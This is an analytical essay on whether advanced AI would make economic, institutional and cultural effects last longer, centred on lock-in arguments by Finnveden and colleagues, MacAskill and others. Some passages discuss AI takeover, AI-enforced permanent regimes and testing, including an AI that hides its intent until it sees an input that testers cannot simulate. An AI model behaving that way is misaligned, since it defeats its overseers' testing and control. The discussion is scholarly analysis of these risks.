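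In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) doubts that labour's share of income will fall to zero. That would require either machines that are perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital that grows without limit. But fast progress also makes machines obsolete, which can stop capital from growing. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a return of 3%, the next machine must earn 33% a year however many already exist. If it ever earns less, accumulation stops, and capital's share of income might settle at 60% or 70%. That resembles the second row of the table, in which gaps still close, but more slowly than before. Albrecht's argument therefore counts against gaps that widen forever but allows for gaps that last much longer than they do now.

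In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the analyst Ben Thompson notes that farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, and that people found new kinds of work that paid far better. He expects people to keep paying for things because another person made them. He also finds it odd to imagine very powerful AI still under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025.

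The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this second point most forcefully in *Dos Capital*. He lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that humans remain the main owners of capital and that governments respect property claims of any size forever. He says their conclusion follows from these assumptions by basic arithmetic, but he sees no reason to accept them. He argues that if AIs may own property, the best investors will be AIs, and they will end up with nearly everything.

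This is the more serious objection, because it makes wealth depend on another channel. If the law protecting a fortune has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, the fortune's half-life cannot exceed 69 years, however carefully the heirs save. Trammell and Patel partly allow for this by saying that the shocks that used to reset inequality could disappear if AI makes the world more stable.

Governments could also close the gap on purpose. Trammell and Patel propose a steep worldwide tax on capital, though they expect coordination to be difficult because owners could move their investments quickly. Albrecht replies that savers would then build less capital, which would lower wages as long as people still earn them.

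The transition could still break up old fortunes. Trammell and Patel point out that the Industrial Revolution moved wealth from landed aristocrats to a new middle class, and they expect ordinary houses to lose importance while young AI firms gain. The wealth distribution at the end of the transition is therefore the one that might last. Money left to grandchildren today would have a lasting effect only if it were held in assets that kept their value through the transition.

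### Towns that outlived their purpose

Boats on American rivers used to stop at falls and rapids, where workers hauled the cargo overland to calmer water. Towns grew up at these portage sites, and some later used the falls to power factories. In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied such sites in the South, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest. Many lie on the fall line, which marks the last rapids before rivers reach the ocean. The original advantages became obsolete long ago, but the sites are still important. *Portage*, an earlier version of the study, even described their importance as increasing.

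Bombed Japanese cities still had their harbours, but portage towns lost their original advantage when railways and lorries replaced the boats. There are two possible explanations for why the towns survived. Buildings, streets and other sunk costs may have kept people there, or the towns may have attracted people because other people were already there, which economists call local increasing returns. Buildings wear out, so if sunk costs were the only cause, we would expect a slow decline. An increase in population fits increasing returns better, and the earlier version of the study explains the finding that way.

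Railways removed the portage towns' original purpose but left the general advantage of being near other people. Advanced AI might weaken that too. If software did office work, or people could do it from anywhere, fewer people would have to live near employers. Trammell and Patel expect proximity to other people to matter less for the value of a home. They also argue that factories without workers could go almost anywhere. Capital would also move quickly, because owners need only put new investment elsewhere. In their example, a country that receives all new investment has twice as much capital as one that receives none after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return.

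Advanced AI would give some locations a new advantage in attracting and keeping investment. Trammell and Patel note that American firms already build data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil, and that a country that attracted the most capital early on might soon outgrow all the others. Thompson's view of human preferences suggests that people might also stay in old towns to be near other people, even if no job required it.

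The history of places therefore gives good evidence that towns can survive the loss of their original purpose, but much less evidence on whether they could survive the loss of every economic reason to live close together. Advanced AI would probably make production less tied to old sites. Where people would live is harder to predict, but the British towns that emptied after Rome fell suggest that the most important factor would be whether a town ever lost enough people to break the continuity of settlement.

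### Records and schools

Writing lets an idea skip generations. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for about 1,400 years, but the texts began to influence people again after Jean-François Champollion deciphered them in the 1820s. An old text has an effect only if it survives and somebody finds it, understands it and acts on it. Cheap search and translation would make old texts much easier to find and understand. AI could also reconstruct damaged passages, though it might invent some of them. None of this would bring back texts that left no trace, and it may not make many more people act on what they read. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think human learning will be hard to speed up, so more old ideas would compete for much the same attention.

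Good AI translation could help or hurt the survival of a language like Navajo. Speakers would have less need to use English at work or with officials, and might find it easier to raise children in Navajo. But their grandchildren could also rely on English translations of old letters and recordings without learning Navajo. In that case the content would survive but people would stop speaking the language, and census data on languages spoken at home would show a loss.

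Whoever controls AI systems can also use them to hide records. Kazeev and Phan point out that Europe's "right to be forgotten" already obliges companies to omit some information, and that some governments require models to endorse particular claims. Companies must obey or leave the market. If most people learned about the past through a few AI systems, one rule could remove an idea from general use even though the documents still existed.

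Schools can close inherited gaps in education. Peru's mita districts historically had less education than their neighbours, but by 2005 more than 95% of children on both sides of the mita boundary attended primary school, with no significant difference between them. The gap in living standards remained. AI tutors might close more gaps in knowledge, but the Peruvian case suggests equal basic schooling does not remove differences that persist through roads and land titles. Cheap expert advice would also make obsolete customs fade faster, if Giuliano and Nunn's model is right. AI could therefore keep more old ideas available while making people less likely to follow them.

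### Why there is no single sign

The table shows the likely direction of AI's effect on each channel if AI remains under human control. The confidence ratings apply to that direction, not to the evidence that the channel mattered in the past.

| Channel | Effect of advanced AI on persistence | Evidence | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upbringing: differences between communities | Shorter if AI gives everyone similar views, longer if it repeats local ones | Many studies of the past, with disputes over size; for AI, only studies of how models and users behave | Low |
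| Institutions: the power of current rulers | Longer | Political theory, and limits on past states such as colonial Peru | Low to moderate |
| Institutions: protections for people whom rulers needed | Shorter | The same | Low to moderate |
| Inherited wealth, after the transition | Longer, if property law survives | Strong evidence on why capital did not replace labour before; theory for full automation | Moderate if both conditions hold, otherwise low |
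| Place: where production happens | Shorter for old sites, perhaps longer for new ones | Bombed cities, Roman towns and portage towns; reasoning about automation | Low to moderate |
| Place: where people live | Unclear | The same historical studies | Low |
| Records: whether old ideas stay available | Longer, unless someone restricts access | Mostly reasoning | Low |
| Schooling: inherited gaps in knowledge | Shorter | The closed primary-school gap in Peru; reasoning about AI tutors | Low |

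Whether advanced AI would make an effect last longer overall depends first on whether the effect needs all of its channels or only one. A fortune needs both heirs who keep it and laws that protect it, so the hazards add up. If careless heirs end it at a rate of 0.1% a year and the law fails at 1% a year, the total hazard is 1.1% a year, and more careful heirs would barely lower it.

Other effects travel along separate routes, any of which can carry part of them. If channel $i$ carries a share $w_i$ with hazard $h_i$, the share left after $t$ years is

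$$S(t) = \sum_i w_i\,e^{-h_i t}.$$

Suppose upbringing and place account for 90% of a family's advantage and inherited wealth for 10%, and that each part now fades at 1% a year. Suppose AI raises the rate to 3% for upbringing and place and lowers it to 0.1% for inherited wealth.

| Years from now | Left without the change | Left with the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 14% |
| 250 | 8% | 8% |
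| 500 | 0.7% | 6% |

With AI, the advantage fades faster for the first two and a half centuries, but after that more of it is left than there would have been without AI. The channel that fades most slowly determines what remains in the long run, even if it carried only a tenth of the effect at the start. Persistence studies seldom measure how much of an effect each channel carries. Dell showed that the mita changed land ownership, schooling and roads, but could not show how much of today's poverty came through each. A forecast for an effect like this one would need those shares as well as the direction of each channel.

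## The argument that AI could make choices last indefinitely

Historical persistence rates would be a bad guide if AI created even one new way of making choices last that had almost no chance of failing in any given year, because it would outlast all the others. Finnveden and colleagues describe one such way, an institution whose officials, soldiers and police are AI systems that keep pursuing a fixed goal. They assume that AGI exists, meaning AI that does every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The argument works even if AI is no smarter than people.

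"AGI and Lock-In" claims that AGI would make it feasible to store a complicated goal without loss, build institutions that pursue it faithfully, and protect those institutions from everything that ended earlier ones. For example, if a government wanted its military AI to refuse unlawful orders for a million years, the text of the rule would have to survive, its meaning would have to stay the same, and its defenders would have to be impossible to overthrow.

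### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at some date if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that date and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't foresee the weather or the exact DNA of future people. If the definition used people's ordinary personal probabilities instead, somebody could "cause" lock-in just by learning a fact about the future.

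Human extinction is a form of lock-in. So is a wave of space settlers leaving in different directions and never being able to coordinate again, although this doesn't fix anyone's values. Global value lock-in is the narrower case in which all powerful actors hold values from a much reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. It doesn't have to be permanent, but Finnveden and colleagues use the term only for cases that last at least millions of years.

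The philosopher Toby Ord instead uses "lock-in" for cases where key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. This leaves unclear who must be unable to change them. AI officials might have the power to repeal a law but never want to, because their designers built them that way. The predictive definition avoids this problem, but its proponents admit that it treats a dictator's rash decree the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

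In Forethought's essay, MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but finds the word awkward because it suggests a frozen state. For example, if the United States became the dominant power after the invention of superintelligence, its government might later change beyond recognition, yet the far future could still differ from the one Chinese dominance would have produced. He therefore speaks of persistent path-dependence, and sees no sharp distinction between lock-in and weaker forms of it.

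### Copying a goal without errors

Writing preserves very little of what its authors thought. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a moral problem that a new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing goals in minds instead. Before taking office in an institution, an AI could spend a long time discussing with the founders how its rules apply to thousands of awkward cases. If scientists learned to emulate whole human brains, the institution could also keep copies of the founders.

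A digital mind is a long string of bits, and engineers know how to protect bits. Keep $n$ copies in different machines. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a probability $p$ of going wrong in a year, independently of the others, and that a machine compares the copies every year and overwrites them all with the majority version. The majority is wrong with probability

$$P = \sum_{k>n/2} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

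The table uses $p = 1\%$, which is far worse than real hardware.

| Copies | Chance that a given bit goes wrong in a year | Wrong bits in a file of a trillion after a million years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.03% | about half, so the file is noise |
| 11 | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | about 440 million |
| 31 | $3 \times 10^{-24}$ | almost certainly none |

Keeping ten times as many copies of a file can preserve it perfectly when it would otherwise degrade into noise. Engineers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. The extra hardware grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from $10^{15}$ steps to $10^{30}$ only doubles it.

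Error correction works this well only if errors in different copies are independent. An earthquake can destroy every disk in a building at once, so the copies have to be stored far apart. More copies don't help against an event that strikes everywhere at once. If such an event has a 0.01% chance each year, the goal's annual hazard is at least 0.01%, whether there are 31 copies or 31 million. Error correction therefore removes ordinary decay, the kind that corrupts manuscripts and stories, but not the risk of worldwide disasters and deliberate attacks. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their case solid, and their reasoning seems sound.

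### Applying an old goal to new cases

Keeping a perfect copy of a rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will apply it as intended. An AI that commands troops has to keep learning about the world, and learning might change its goals. New facts wouldn't change those goals if they were stored in a separate module, but human values seem to be spread over many habits and intuitions, and an AGI's might be too.

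The meaning of a stored rule can also change. A century from now, the state might have merged with two neighbours, and AI systems might draft its laws. The rule would still forbid unlawful orders, but it would no longer be obvious whose law counted, or whether a law that no human had read counted.

For such cases, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift, telling it what it needs to know, and asking it for a ruling. The institution could brief several copies differently and let them argue, so that no single briefing determines the answer. The AI systems that do daily work would aim to do what this slower procedure would recommend, and supervisors would often reset them to a well-tested state. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

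A stored copy of a mind from 2040 that has to judge a dispute in the year 50,000 must first learn most of what happened in between, and the more it learns, the more its values may change. Majority voting among copies cancels random drift, but copies of the same mind share the same blind spots, so they may all make the same mistakes. File storage is so safe because errors in different copies of a file are independent, which is mostly not true of mistakes in judgment by copies of a mind.

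Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could handle such systematic failures by keeping its AI systems away from any input that destabilizes them and accepting a mediocre but harmless decision instead. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or halt technological progress. That would probably work for a long time on Earth, because a society that never faces a new situation never has to reinterpret its rules. But a society that stops inventing too early can't leave the planet before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

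Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, doubts that immortality produces stable values. He argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive any member, yet their values change greatly, and that software can also be immortal but "consistently rots". He was reviewing MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, not the scheme of resets and supervisors, which answers part of his objection. Most software rots because the systems around it change while it stays the same. An institution could prevent that if it controlled its surroundings, but not if it had rivals, so this answer depends on the institution being dominant.

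Nobody yet knows how to build AI that reliably shares a given goal. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this alignment problem. The AI needs to be only about as capable as a person, and it can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban its competitors. Its values needn't match the founders' exactly. If an AI keeps 90% of the founders' values and never has to pass them on again, it preserves more after six generations than humans who keep 98% with each generation.

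If the problem remains unsolved, they expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, which would also make historical persistence rates a poor guide. They treat a middle case too briefly. AI systems might be good enough for office work but still behave badly often enough that no government dares to give them irrevocable power. Human officials would then stay in charge, and institutions would keep changing as they have in the past.

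Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though they admit they can't rule out every source of it. For an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution's total risk of failure must stay below about 1 in 1.4 million a year. Confirming that by observation with 95% confidence would take about 4.3 million years of operation without a failure.

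Copies running in parallel could supply those years, but only in situations that the testers can simulate. An AI that intended to misbehave might wait for something they can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising the AI whenever such an input appears and inspecting its internal workings. They acknowledge that it is uncertain how far anyone will be able to read an AGI's intentions this way.

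### Accidents, rebels and outsiders

Natural disasters are the easiest threat to quantify. Ord estimates the risk that one destroys humanity or permanently ends civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, about one in a million per year, a civilisation would last a million years on average, with a half-life of about 690,000 years. Machines should be at less risk because germs don't infect them. Asteroids and supervolcanoes kill mostly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, which matters little to a society that runs on nuclear power.

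Rebellions usually succeed when soldiers or officials join them or stand aside, which loyal AI systems would not do. To show that the rest of the population couldn't win on its own, Finnveden and colleagues imagine one AI watching each person all the time. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching 8 billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $19 trillion a year after two decades, and an economy with AGI might be much larger than today's. The surveillance would therefore become affordable some time after AGI arrives, but not immediately.

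They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. A dominant institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space without permission. It might also have to suppress newer AI systems if they were more capable than its own stable ones.

If nobody on Earth is left to resist, the remaining limits are physical. The table below gives the claimed durations and what each requires. The probabilities are for whether such a society is feasible, not whether anyone will build it.

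| Duration | What the institution must survive | Confidence of Finnveden and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Millions of years | Its own drift, disasters and rebels, if necessary by giving up growth and invention | "especially confident" |
| Billions of years | Also the end of life on Earth, which requires space travel, and possibly alien civilisations | Lower, mainly because of aliens |
| A trillion years | Also physical events that nobody can foresee in a universe 13 billion years old | More likely than not if no aliens interfere, and at least 20% |

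Hanson also expects aliens to arrive in roughly a billion years, and so concludes that "forever" is not at issue. This hardly affects the argument here, because a billion years is about 100,000 times the longest period over which anyone has tried to trace the effects of early farming.

The argument is weakest on how an institution would become dominant in the first place, before it faces any of these threats. The claim about millions of years applies to an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. Finnveden and colleagues defend in detail their account of what would happen after that. On how it would come about, they observe only that a world government has not been technically possible for long, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

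### Why upheaval might end

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel that will eventually settle. He expects this because people will gain more control over what comes after them and fewer events will disrupt their plans.

His first means of control is AI institutions, which he says don't require a single world power. Two countries could bind themselves by a treaty if each could inspect the other's military and police AI and confirm that it was loyal to the treaty. Such inspections would require much better tools for interpreting AI systems than exist today.

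AI could also make choices last by making leaders immortal. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. A less speculative possibility is that medicine stops ageing, so that leaders never hand over to successors who disagree with them. The evidence on how much this would matter is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cited before it was published, found that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

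Both can be right, because a regime may survive its founder's death and still reverse its choices. Sandberg's figure also reflects how hazards add up. For example, a hypothetical dictator who faces a 6% chance of overthrow and a 2% chance of death each year lasts 12.5 years on average. Removing the risk of death raises this to about 17 years. Removing the risk of overthrow instead raises it to 50, and removing both leaves no limit. So a technology that prevents death may seem to make little difference alone, but it could matter a great deal once AI soldiers had made coups impossible.

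Choosing the values of the next generation would remove another source of change. Children never inherit their parents' values exactly, and the physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might one day choose their children's. A dictator could then have subjects who sincerely supported him, and he would not need to watch them. Even without a dictator, each generation might build its own moral views into the next. But designers can also change their designs, as developers do with new versions of a model, so the ability to choose values might either preserve them or make them change faster.

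Self-modification, the last means of control MacAskill lists, could also either make choices last or bring change. A religious believer might make his faith immune to any evidence, and social pressure might lead others to make their horror of an unpopular opinion permanent. Someone else could use self-modification to take on a new character every decade. Only changes that prevent their own reversal would tend to last, such as a wish to obey one's teacher together with a wish to keep that wish. Even these would affect the world only if the people who made them held power for a long time.

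His other mechanisms would reduce disruption. At technological maturity, when people have made all the major inventions, no new one could change society as farming did by favouring hierarchies, or as the printing press did by helping Protestantism spread. Society might then change little because technology, population and the economy would no longer be changing quickly.

But slower invention could make competition more effective. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi argues that fast technical change has protected many uncompetitive customs, because the practices that win under one technology don't have time to spread before the next arrives. Once technology matures, winning practices would have time to spread. Values could still become stable, but they would be the values that won the competition, which might not be ones that anyone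 chose.

Concentrated power would remove that competition. A world dictator could still change his mind or give up power, so the future might stay open. MacAskill accepts this but thinks the future is less likely to stay open than under freer governments, because a dictator never has to hear opposing arguments. He also fears that the people who win contests for such power tend to be unusually cruel.

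The remaining mechanism, defence-dominance, works even if power stays dispersed. It means that holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until new weapons ended it. If defenders had the advantage when invention stopped, they could keep it. MacAskill thinks star systems might be almost impossible to conquer, in which case their first owners could keep them indefinitely.

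The method of dividing up the stars would then matter a great deal. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the groups strongest at the time would own nearly everything, while an auction would favour the richest. The division might come soon after an intelligence explosion, because sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. No past case resembles this, so the claim that defenders would win rests on theory about distances and weapons.

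### How a short hold on power could become a long one

A government can start trying to entrench itself before any of these technologies is ready. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure ten years in power, use those years to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that an institution can invest in stability gradually, improve its AI as it goes, and decide only later exactly what to preserve.

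Whether this sequence leads to permanence depends on how quickly the risk falls. The table starts from a 10% chance that the leaders lose power in the first ten years. It shows the chance that they are still in power if the risk per year never falls, if each doubled period is as risky as the one before, and if each doubled period is half as risky as the one before.

| Years since the start | Same risk every year | Each doubled period equally risky | Each doubled period half as risky |
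| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 1,270 | 0.0002% | 48% | 81% |
| 10,230 | effectively nothing | 35% | 81% |
| About 10 million | effectively nothing | 12% | 81% |

In the third column, the yearly hazard is inversely proportional to the regime's age, $c/t$. The total hazard then grows with the logarithm of time, so the regime is certain to end, though perhaps only after millions of years. The total hazard stays finite only in the last column, where most regimes that survive their first century last forever. MacAskill's argument for indefinite lock-in requires something like the last column, but the third would be enough for an effect that outlasts every historical precedent.

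He gives no evidence that the risk would fall so fast, and the history of ordinary governments can't provide any, because they all continued to depend on mortal staff. But the sequence could plausibly start before AGI exists, and he suggests that even the framers of the US Constitution may have started one.

### From feasible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues grant that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution they could never change. A population could also make its society stable against every source of change except its own votes, which would protect people's power to choose without making any of their choices permanent.

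Their most general reason to expect some lock-in anyway is that societies can enter a stable state but can't easily leave one. If a society had a 0.1% chance of entering such a state each year, the chance that it had done so would be 63% after 1,000 years and 99% after 5,000. This argument assumes that the annual chance stays constant, the kind of assumption the rest of their paper warns against. They reply that if the chance fell to nearly zero for good, something must have made the world stable in at least that respect. That is true, but the source of stability could be a lasting ban on permanent regimes, which is a very different outcome from a permanent regime.

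History shows that some rulers would try to make their choices last indefinitely. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten banned the worship of every god but one and named a monument "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", but the old religion returned after his death. MacAskill lists many purges, including the crusade against the Cathars in medieval France, in which Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 people and helped wipe out the Cathar faith. He also cites Mary I of England, who burned Protestants, and Elizabeth I, who outlawed the Catholic Mass a few years later. These cases are good evidence that rulers want their choices to last but poor evidence that they succeed, since Elizabeth undid Mary's work almost immediately.

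Caution might be a stronger motive than ambition for making choices last. If AI systems thought and invented far faster than people, human leaders could live through centuries' worth of wars and power shifts in a few years. They would need extraordinary stability just to stay safe during their own lifetimes, and once they had it, extending it might take little extra effort. Many people who dislike dictatorship would also like to make certain things permanent, such as basic rights or a ban on weapons that could end civilisation.

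MacAskill puts a number on his view. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Let $V$ be the future's value and $C$ everything that happens before 2100. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = E[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid C)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[V \mid C]),$$

and his estimate is that the last term makes up about a third of the total. Suppose the future will be either good or bad and the odds are now even. A fall of a third could mean that by 2100 an informed observer would put the odds at about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other. It could also mean that there is a one-in-three chance that the matter is completely settled by then and a two-in-three chance that nothing has changed.

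The figure is a personal judgement about how much this century will decide, not the probability of lock-in, and others could reasonably give a tenth or a half. It also doesn't measure influence. If a coin toss decided which country built superintelligence first, the toss would reduce the variance a great deal without giving anyone influence over the outcome. The estimate therefore doesn't affect Thorstad's argument from washing out.

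MacAskill replies to Thorstad by questioning the exception that sceptics make for extinction. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space. On these figures, the chance that the region would stay empty is only about 25%.

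Preventing extinction therefore largely determines who lives here, so calling it good requires comparing human civilisation with its replacement. MacAskill argues that anyone who feels able to make that comparison can't dismiss every comparison between human futures as hopeless. The argument is fair when applied to people who value preventing extinction only for the sake of the far future. But he has almost no evidence for his guesses about evolution and aliens, and if they are much too high, extinction keeps most of its special status.

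### Competition as the remaining source of change

In a series of essays, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that this could be the most important century in history because of AI. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, calls lock-in one of the two weakest parts of that case and describes his own earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He argues that without lock-in, this century would still be the last chance to shape the move from a world run by humans to one run by something very different, even if billions of unpredictable years followed. His support for the lock-in argument is not independent of the paper by Finnveden and colleagues, because he relied on informal notes by Jess Riedel, whose unfinished report became part of that paper.

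Karnofsky argues that emperors and dictators who wanted to keep things as they were failed partly because of ageing, the replacement of one generation by another, the limited reach of governments, natural events, and the wish of many governments to keep improving their societies. He thinks that technology could greatly weaken each of these causes. Competition between societies is different, because technology strengthens the attacker as well as the defender, so a government with complete control at home can still lose a war.

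He sees several ways competition could end. The first country to automate research might make centuries' worth of progress within months and overpower the rest. The great powers might see this coming and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or space settlements might be too hard to attack. Any of these would make lock-in possible, but he doesn't claim to know whether any will happen.

Assadi starts from the same three possibilities. He finds it hard to see how competition could fail to shape the future without a world government, strong cooperation between states or a strong advantage for defenders. If someone gives the first an even chance, the second an even chance if the first fails, and the third an even chance if both fail, there is a one in eight chance that none of them happens. The probability that humanity doesn't choose its future is then at least one in eight. Assadi doesn't defend particular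 numbers. He argues only that a person must be very confident about at least one of these conditions to ignore the possibility that humanity won't choose its future.

His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were often worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but an area of farmland could support more people, so farming societies won the fights over land whether or not anyone preferred the result. In the same way, an institution that forbade philosophy or better AI in order to stay stable might lose to a neighbour that allowed them. Finnveden and colleagues answer this objection only for an institution without serious rivals. A power that can't eliminate its competitors has to keep changing, and its goals could drift with each change.

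A world government would remove that pressure, but Hanson thinks it would cause the problem it was meant to solve. MacAskill would like humanity to keep its options open and reflect for a long time before committing to any values. Hanson argues that any body strong enough to hold back competition for that long could impose its own values, and he guesses that values would converge much faster under such a regulator than through competition. He doesn't show this, but the danger is real, because the same police and military AI could enforce a long reflection or end it. The outcome would then depend mostly on who could give that AI orders.

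A future shaped by competition may be stable and predictable without preserving any choice made in this century. Karnofsky mentions the possibility that hard-working, aggressive digital beings come to fill most of the galaxy because nothing else can keep up. That outcome would last, but it would be the same whatever anybody decided. Suppose armies whose AI obeys every order consistently defeat armies whose AI refuses unlawful ones. A government could keep perfect copies of a rule requiring its AI to refuse unlawful orders, but the rule would end when its army was defeated.

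## Whether earlier actions matter only through the AI transition

If the AI transition settles the long-run course of civilisation, earlier actions matter afterwards only through their effects on who led the transition, what values those leaders held and what rules bound them. This bottleneck idea fits what MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, calls the Value Lock-In view, on which almost everything that matters for the fate of the universe happens within a few decades or a century. He notes that people who lived earlier could still have had great influence if they had a chance to prevent extinction or to shape the values of those alive at lock-in.

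Let $x$ be a possible state of the world at the end of the transition and $F$ some feature of the far future. On the bottleneck idea, once $x$ is given, earlier actions make no further difference to the chance of $F$. The effect of doing $a$ instead of $b$ is therefore

$$\sum_x P(F \mid x)\,\bigl[P(x \mid a) - P(x \mid b)\bigr].$$

Suppose a procurement rule raises from 50% to 52% the chance that the leading power leaves the AI transition with military AI that refuses unlawful orders. Suppose also that armies a thousand years later have an 80% chance of obeying the law if the leading power has such AI and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The rule then makes law-abiding armies in a thousand years one percentage point more likely ($0.02 \times 50$). The rule might also prevent a massacre in 2035, which would matter enormously to the people it saved but would add nothing to the long-run figure unless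 it changed the transition.

Some campaigners already plan in roughly these terms. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* argues that AI could transform the world by about 2030. It suggests that advocates push harder for immediate results than for results five or more years away, or try to make AI systems, or whoever controls them, care more about animals. Immediate results would help animals before the transition, and concern for animals might last through it. A campaign for a welfare law that takes effect in 2040 might achieve nothing before the transition, and its effects might not last through it.

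### A model with two periods

Suppose an effect faces a hazard $h_1$ until the transition, $T$ years from now. If it is still there, it passes through with probability $p$, and afterwards it faces a hazard $h_2$. Using the constant-hazard formula in each period, its expected duration is

$$E = \frac{1-e^{-h_1T}}{h_1} + e^{-h_1T}\,\frac{p}{h_2}.$$

The first term is the average time the effect lasts before the transition. In the second, $e^{-h_1T}$ is the chance that the effect lasts until the transition, and $1/h_2$ is the average time it lasts afterward if it survives the transition.

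If $h_1 = 1\%$ a year, $T = 15$ and $p = 0.2$, the effect has an 86% chance of reaching the transition and a 17% chance of lasting beyond it. Fifteen years is a guess, but a reasonable one. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045.

| Hazard after the transition | Expected years before it | Expected years after it | Total |
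| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% a year | 13.9 | 1.7 | about 16 |
| 0.01% a year | 13.9 | 1,721 | about 1,735 |

If someone gives the durable case a 5% chance and the other case 95%, the expected duration is $0.95 \times 15.7 + 0.05 \times 1{,}735 \approx 102$ years. This is close to the 100-year average for an effect with a constant 1% hazard, but the two durations are distributed very differently.

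| | Hazard stays at 1% | Mixture of the two cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average duration | 100 years | 102 years |
| Median duration | 69 years | 15 years |
| Chance of lasting 100 years | 37% | 0.9% |
| Chance of lasting 10,000 years | effectively nothing | 0.3% |

The median is 15 years because the transition ends most of the effects that reach it. About 85% of the average comes from outcomes with a combined probability below 1%, in which the effect survives the transition and the world afterwards is durable. Someone who knew only the average might conclude that historical rates still applied, but neither the effects that the transition ends nor those that survive into a durable world would behave as history suggests.

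The agreement is also an accident of the numbers. The formula can be rewritten as

$$E = \frac{1}{h_1} + e^{-h_1T}\left(p\,\overline{\frac{1}{h_2}} - \frac{1}{h_1}\right),$$

where the bar marks an average over the possible cases. The result equals the historical average $1/h_1$ only when the bracket is zero. Here $p\,\overline{1/h_2}$ is $0.2 \times (0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 10{,}000) = 101.9$ years, so the bracket is close to zero and the date of the transition hardly matters. Moving it from 15 to 50 years away leaves the average at about 101 years, though the median rises to 50. But if the durable case had a hazard of one in a million a year, the average would be about 8,600 years.

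An effect's value also depends on whether it keeps doing good, not just on how long it lasts. Suppose an effect does one unit of good in each year before the transition, and afterwards is equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm a year. The expected value of the later years is zero, so an effect that lasts 102 years on average is worth only 13.9 years of good. With a 60% chance of good, it is worth about 31. This is Thorstad's washing out again, and the bottleneck makes it harder to avoid, because people have to predict what a rule or a habit will do in a world unlike the one they know.

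### The American founders

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have got some of their values through such a bottleneck. They wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have lasted for over 250 years in modified but recognisable form, while the country became more powerful. He thinks that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence, and the resulting order includes AI-enforced institutions based on those ideas, the founders will have steered the far future in a direction they would have preferred.

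If, for illustration, there were a 50% chance that the United States leads in AI, a 40% chance that AI then enforces its institutions, and a 50% chance that these rest on the founders' ideas, the chance of all three would be 10%. The founders' influence would be smaller than that, because liberal ideas might have reached the same position even if the American colonies had stayed British, as Canada did. If the chance of that were 7%, the founders would have added three percentage points.

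It is also unclear how much of the result would be the founders' doing. The Constitution of 1787 protected slavery, which the country abolished in 1865 after a civil war. The constitution that survives is partly the work of people who fought against something the founders had written into it. And MacAskill can choose this example because the United States happens to be a leading AI power. A person in the 1790s would have had to choose among many new constitutions, and the average written constitution has lasted only 17 years.

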